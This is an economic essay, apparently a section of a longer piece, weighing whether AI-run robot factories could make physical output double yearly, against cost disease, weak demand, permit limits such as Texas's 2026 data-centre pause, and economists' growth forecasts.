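Suppose people initially spend 30 per cent of their income on machine-made goods and 70 per cent on services from other people, such as teaching and nursing. Output of the goods doubles every year, while output of the services stays the same. The two are fairly poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. Each doubling then cuts the price of the goods relative to services to a quarter of its previous level. People buy twice as many goods, but their spending on goods relative to services halves.

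| Year | Machine-made output | Share of spending on it | Real GDP | GDP growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 30% | 1.00× | – |
| 1 | 2× | 18% | 1.18× | 18% |
| 2 | 4× | 10% | 1.29× | 10% |
| 3 | 8× | 5% | 1.36× | 5% |
| 5 | 32× | 1% | 1.41× | 1% |

After five years there are 32 times as many machine-made goods, but GDP has risen by only 41 per cent and can never rise by more than 43 per cent. Economists call this cost disease, or Baumol's disease. Computers are a real example. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a phone now contains over 100 million times as many transistors as a computer could in the early 1970s, but computers' share of GDP has fallen because their prices dropped so quickly.

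The example leaves out investment, which GDP also counts. If 60 per cent of all spending went on new factories and builders completed twice as many the next year, that alone would raise GDP by 60 per cent, measured at the first year's prices. So GDP would probably grow very fast while people were reinvesting heavily, then slow down.

Whether to measure growth by physical output or GDP depends on the question. Binder prefers physical output because military power and material abundance depend on how much gets built. GDP growth, the slower figure, better reflects the gains of someone whose main expense is a nurse. A forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself rule out an industrial explosion.

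### Who would want so much output

If the number of factories doubled every year, they would soon make more than today's customers could use. At first this would hardly matter, because most of the output would be machines bought by companies building more factories. But investors will pay for a steel mill only if they expect people to want the products eventually made from its steel.

Binder replies that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, even without counting things few people can afford now, such as custom-built mansions. At Binder's 20-month doubling time for an economy that reinvests half its output, a tenfold increase would take about five and a half years. So unmet need could absorb the first three or four doublings. It is harder to say whether people would want a thousand times as much, and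 it may depend on goods nobody has invented.

People who need houses may also be unable to pay for them. Jones and Tonetti put labour's share of GDP at around two thirds. If machines replaced workers, most of that income would go to the machines' owners unless governments taxed and redistributed it. Jones notes that rich countries already redistribute a great deal, and that they would have far more to share if AI transformed the economy. But in a country that redistributed little, factories could sit idle because people were too poor to buy their products.

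Governments could make up for weak consumer demand. A state that feared its neighbour might buy drones and shells without any natural limit, and could also order power stations and data centres for strategic reasons. Weak consumer demand would therefore be more likely to change what the factories made than to stop them multiplying, at least while rival states were arming.

### Permits and local opposition

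Companies are often slow to use technology that works. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) lists several reasons AI does not immediately replace people at every task it can do. Someone has to check its work, fit it into existing systems and accept legal liability for its mistakes. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after a famous race for driverless vehicles in 2005. Binder thinks AI workers would spread faster because they would be more like skilled recruits than a new kind of vehicle. His view is plausible for office work, but a robot still needs a site, a power supply and permission to operate.

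Texas has already withheld that permission from new data centres. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered the state's utility regulator and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data centre that wanted to join the grid, and to connect no more until the audits were finished. Companies have to disclose their funding, owners, water and electricity use, and plans to limit noise and traffic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT also postponed a study of how much power the first batch of large projects could have.

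Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that the state's record peak demand, set that July, was 91 gigawatts. Many of these projects might never have gone ahead anyway, since a place in the queue does not guarantee construction.

The order has large gaps. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) explains that it may not apply to projects that generate all their own power on site, or to those in about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres could face delays, out of more than 1,800 projects of all kinds in the queue. The state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, dismissed the order as "all hat and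 no cattle". In August, nobody knew how long the audits would take.

Binder argues that if one American state drives out robot factories through regulation, they will move to a neighbouring state. The exemptions in Texas partly support him, because they give companies a reason to build their own power plants or choose another county. But Texas had itself seemed a likely destination before its pause, since it had the country's fastest-growing data centre market and its governor had spent months promoting it. Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that New York has gone further and imposed a statewide moratorium. Politicians in very different states can evidently turn against large projects at about the same time when residents worry about their bills and their water.

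An industrial explosion would give residents much more to object to than data centres do. Mines, smelters and chemical plants also need land and electricity, and they bring dust, traffic and pollution as well. Workers might object too, and they would have the most power early on, while robots still depended on people to build and repair them. A strike at a gearbox factory could stop production in the first years but would achieve little once machines ran the plant.

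### Whether a delay only postpones growth

Binder accepts that regulation and slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion, but he doubts they would prevent one. He considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

A temporary ban would only delay growth. Suppose an economy could double every year, but a ban stops it from growing for the first three years. After ten years, it would be 128 times its original size instead of 1,024 times, and it would reach 1,024 times three years later. Growth might be faster after the ban, because AI research could continue during it and supply better designs.

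Permit delays for new plants also slow growth much less than equally long delays in construction. If every permit takes a year and industry doubles every year, builders have to apply for twice as many plants as they are ready to start at the time. No capital sits idle as long as they apply before buying any steel.

A limit on the number of approvals is far more serious. Suppose there are 100 plants and officials can approve only 100 more each year. After ten years there will be 1,100 plants, compared with 102,400 if the number had doubled every year. Such a limit can arise unintentionally if the law requires a person to inspect each site and sign each permit. Output can then grow only as fast as the number of inspectors or the size of each plant. AI could prepare the paperwork, but it could not remove the limit unless governments let it make the decision.

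According to Forethought's summary of an interview with Binder, he expects roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. His tables include the cost of equipment that American firms had bought by 2017 to comply with regulations, but they don't cover rules that limit how many factories anyone may build. Such limits merely delay growth if they eventually end or rise as industry grows, which depends on whether governments want them to.

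### Why governments might not hold back

Binder expects governments to give way mainly because of competition. If the United States renounced robot factories and China did not, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from building or importing the robots, and the temptation would remain for as long as the technology existed. He concludes that at least one country would allow robot factories.

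He calculates that when output doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. This applies once both economies have been growing at full speed for some time, because at the start the automated part of each country's economy is small compared with the ordinary part. The table uses the simple model of an automated sector that grows at 0.6 a year and receives 13 per cent of GDP from outside, for two countries that start equal, with one beginning two years after the other.

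| Years since the leader began | Leader's total output | Follower's total output | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2× | 1.0× | 1.2 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.7× | 1.2× | 1.5 to 1 |
| 6 | 3.6× | 1.7× | 2.1 to 1 |
| 8 | 9.7× | 3.6× | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 30× | 9.7× | 3.1 to 1 |

The leader's advantage levels off at about 3.3 to 1, because at this rate a doubling takes slightly more than a year. A follower that started with a larger economy could still be ahead. But after four years the leader's advantage in automated factories alone is already more than four to one, and those factories could make drones in large numbers.

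Davidson and MacAskill suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, according to Forethought's summary of their conversation. An economy that grows at 2.3 per cent a year takes 30 years to double, but it usually does so by adopting better technology. A country that doubled its economy by copying its existing factories would get twice as many of the same weapons. It would gain a technological lead only if it also used the extra output for research.

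"The Industrial Explosion" also discusses why authoritarian states might have an advantage, and whether one could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. An authoritarian government can hold down consumption to free resources for machinery, and it can override local opposition like that which led to the pause in Texas. But it might waste those resources. One reader of the Forethought page argued that even a superintelligent planner would struggle to find out what people want without market prices. That problem is smaller in a rapid build-up, because a planner who wants power stations and machine tools doesn't need to know much about consumers' tastes.

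Full automation could also weaken democratic restraint. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over them. A government that could get its revenue and its army from machines would have less reason to listen to people who wanted it to slow down.

### What could break the competition argument

An agreement to hold back would be hard to sustain but perhaps easier to check than Binder implies, because thousands of new smelters and power stations are harder to hide than a computer program. Only one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, so a few governments could restrict supplies to everyone else for years. They can also act quickly, as the United States did when, according to Binder, it briefly put export controls on an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, within days of its release. Such restrictions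 would weaken as other countries learned to make the equipment or do without it, so an agreement would have to be in place early.

Trade dependence would hold back many countries even without an agreement, because their industry could not outgrow the supply of imported parts for long. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for a huge industrial base, but few of them could also make their own chips, gearboxes and machine tools. The race would at first be limited to a few large economies and their allies. Having fewer governments involved would make restraint easier to negotiate, but it would also make each government more afraid of the others.

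War, or the threat of it, could slow growth or speed it up. A government that expected to be outproduced three to one within ten years might attack or sabotage its rival while their forces were still equal. Power stations and transformers are large, fixed targets, and the loss of a few could idle many factories. But the threat of war could also make governments spend far more on industry, as they did in the 1940s. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect some countries to build quickly, but it gives little support to the smooth yearly doubling in Binder's model.

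### What economists forecast

Most economists expect nothing like an industrial explosion in the next few decades. Daron Acemoglu's much-cited 2024 paper estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and got 0.7 points. Low estimates usually assume that companies can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. They also allow for the evidence on savings coming mostly from tasks that are easy for AI (*Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026). Binder objects that a low estimate of this kind essentially assumes AI will keep its 2023 abilities for a decade. Even if the estimate is right about those abilities, it doesn't cover what robots that could run a factory would do.

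For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected GDP to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 per cent in typical official and private forecasts. Asked about a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts forecast growth of about 4 per cent a year by 2050. They disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive.

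Other economists take explosive growth more seriously. Jones and Tonetti cite a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and several papers co-written by Anton Korinek, as showing that growth could become explosive if AI automates both production and research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a 2026 model by Davidson and co-authors that reaches a similar result even with bottlenecks, if automation advances fast enough. These papers identify conditions under which growth would explode, but do not establish that the conditions will be met.

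The forecasts look less contradictory next to their assumptions about AI.

| Forecast | What AI and robots can do | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | A limited share of tasks | Less than 0.1 points a year extra |
| Survey, median | Whatever each respondent expects | 2.5% a year |
| Survey, rapid progress | Surpass people at many tasks | About 4% a year by 2050 |
| Jones and Tonetti, past trend | Take over tasks at the historical pace | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
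| Jones and Tonetti, computer trend | Improve as fast as computers have | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Bayesian Investor | General labour by about 2030 | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Binder | Every task in production | Physical output doubles about once a year |

Much of the range comes from disagreement about how much work machines will do, and when. Jones doubts that machines will take over work quickly, because American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines and computers. This record is strong evidence that an ordinary invention won't speed up growth, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace workers entirely, because none of those inventions let an economy manufacture its own workforce. Binder's calculation doesn't settle the question either. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026)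 commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

If machines took over every task, Jones and Tonetti's model would also produce explosive growth, but it would start more slowly than in Binder's. In their model, the economy invests 20 per cent of GDP, loses 5 per cent of its capital to wear each year and begins with $2.50 of capital for every dollar of yearly output. Capital would therefore grow by only 3 per cent a year at first (0.20/2.5 − 0.05), even with full automation, and its growth would speed up only as machines improved. Binder's economy grows about 20 times as fast because it reinvests everything and makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings.
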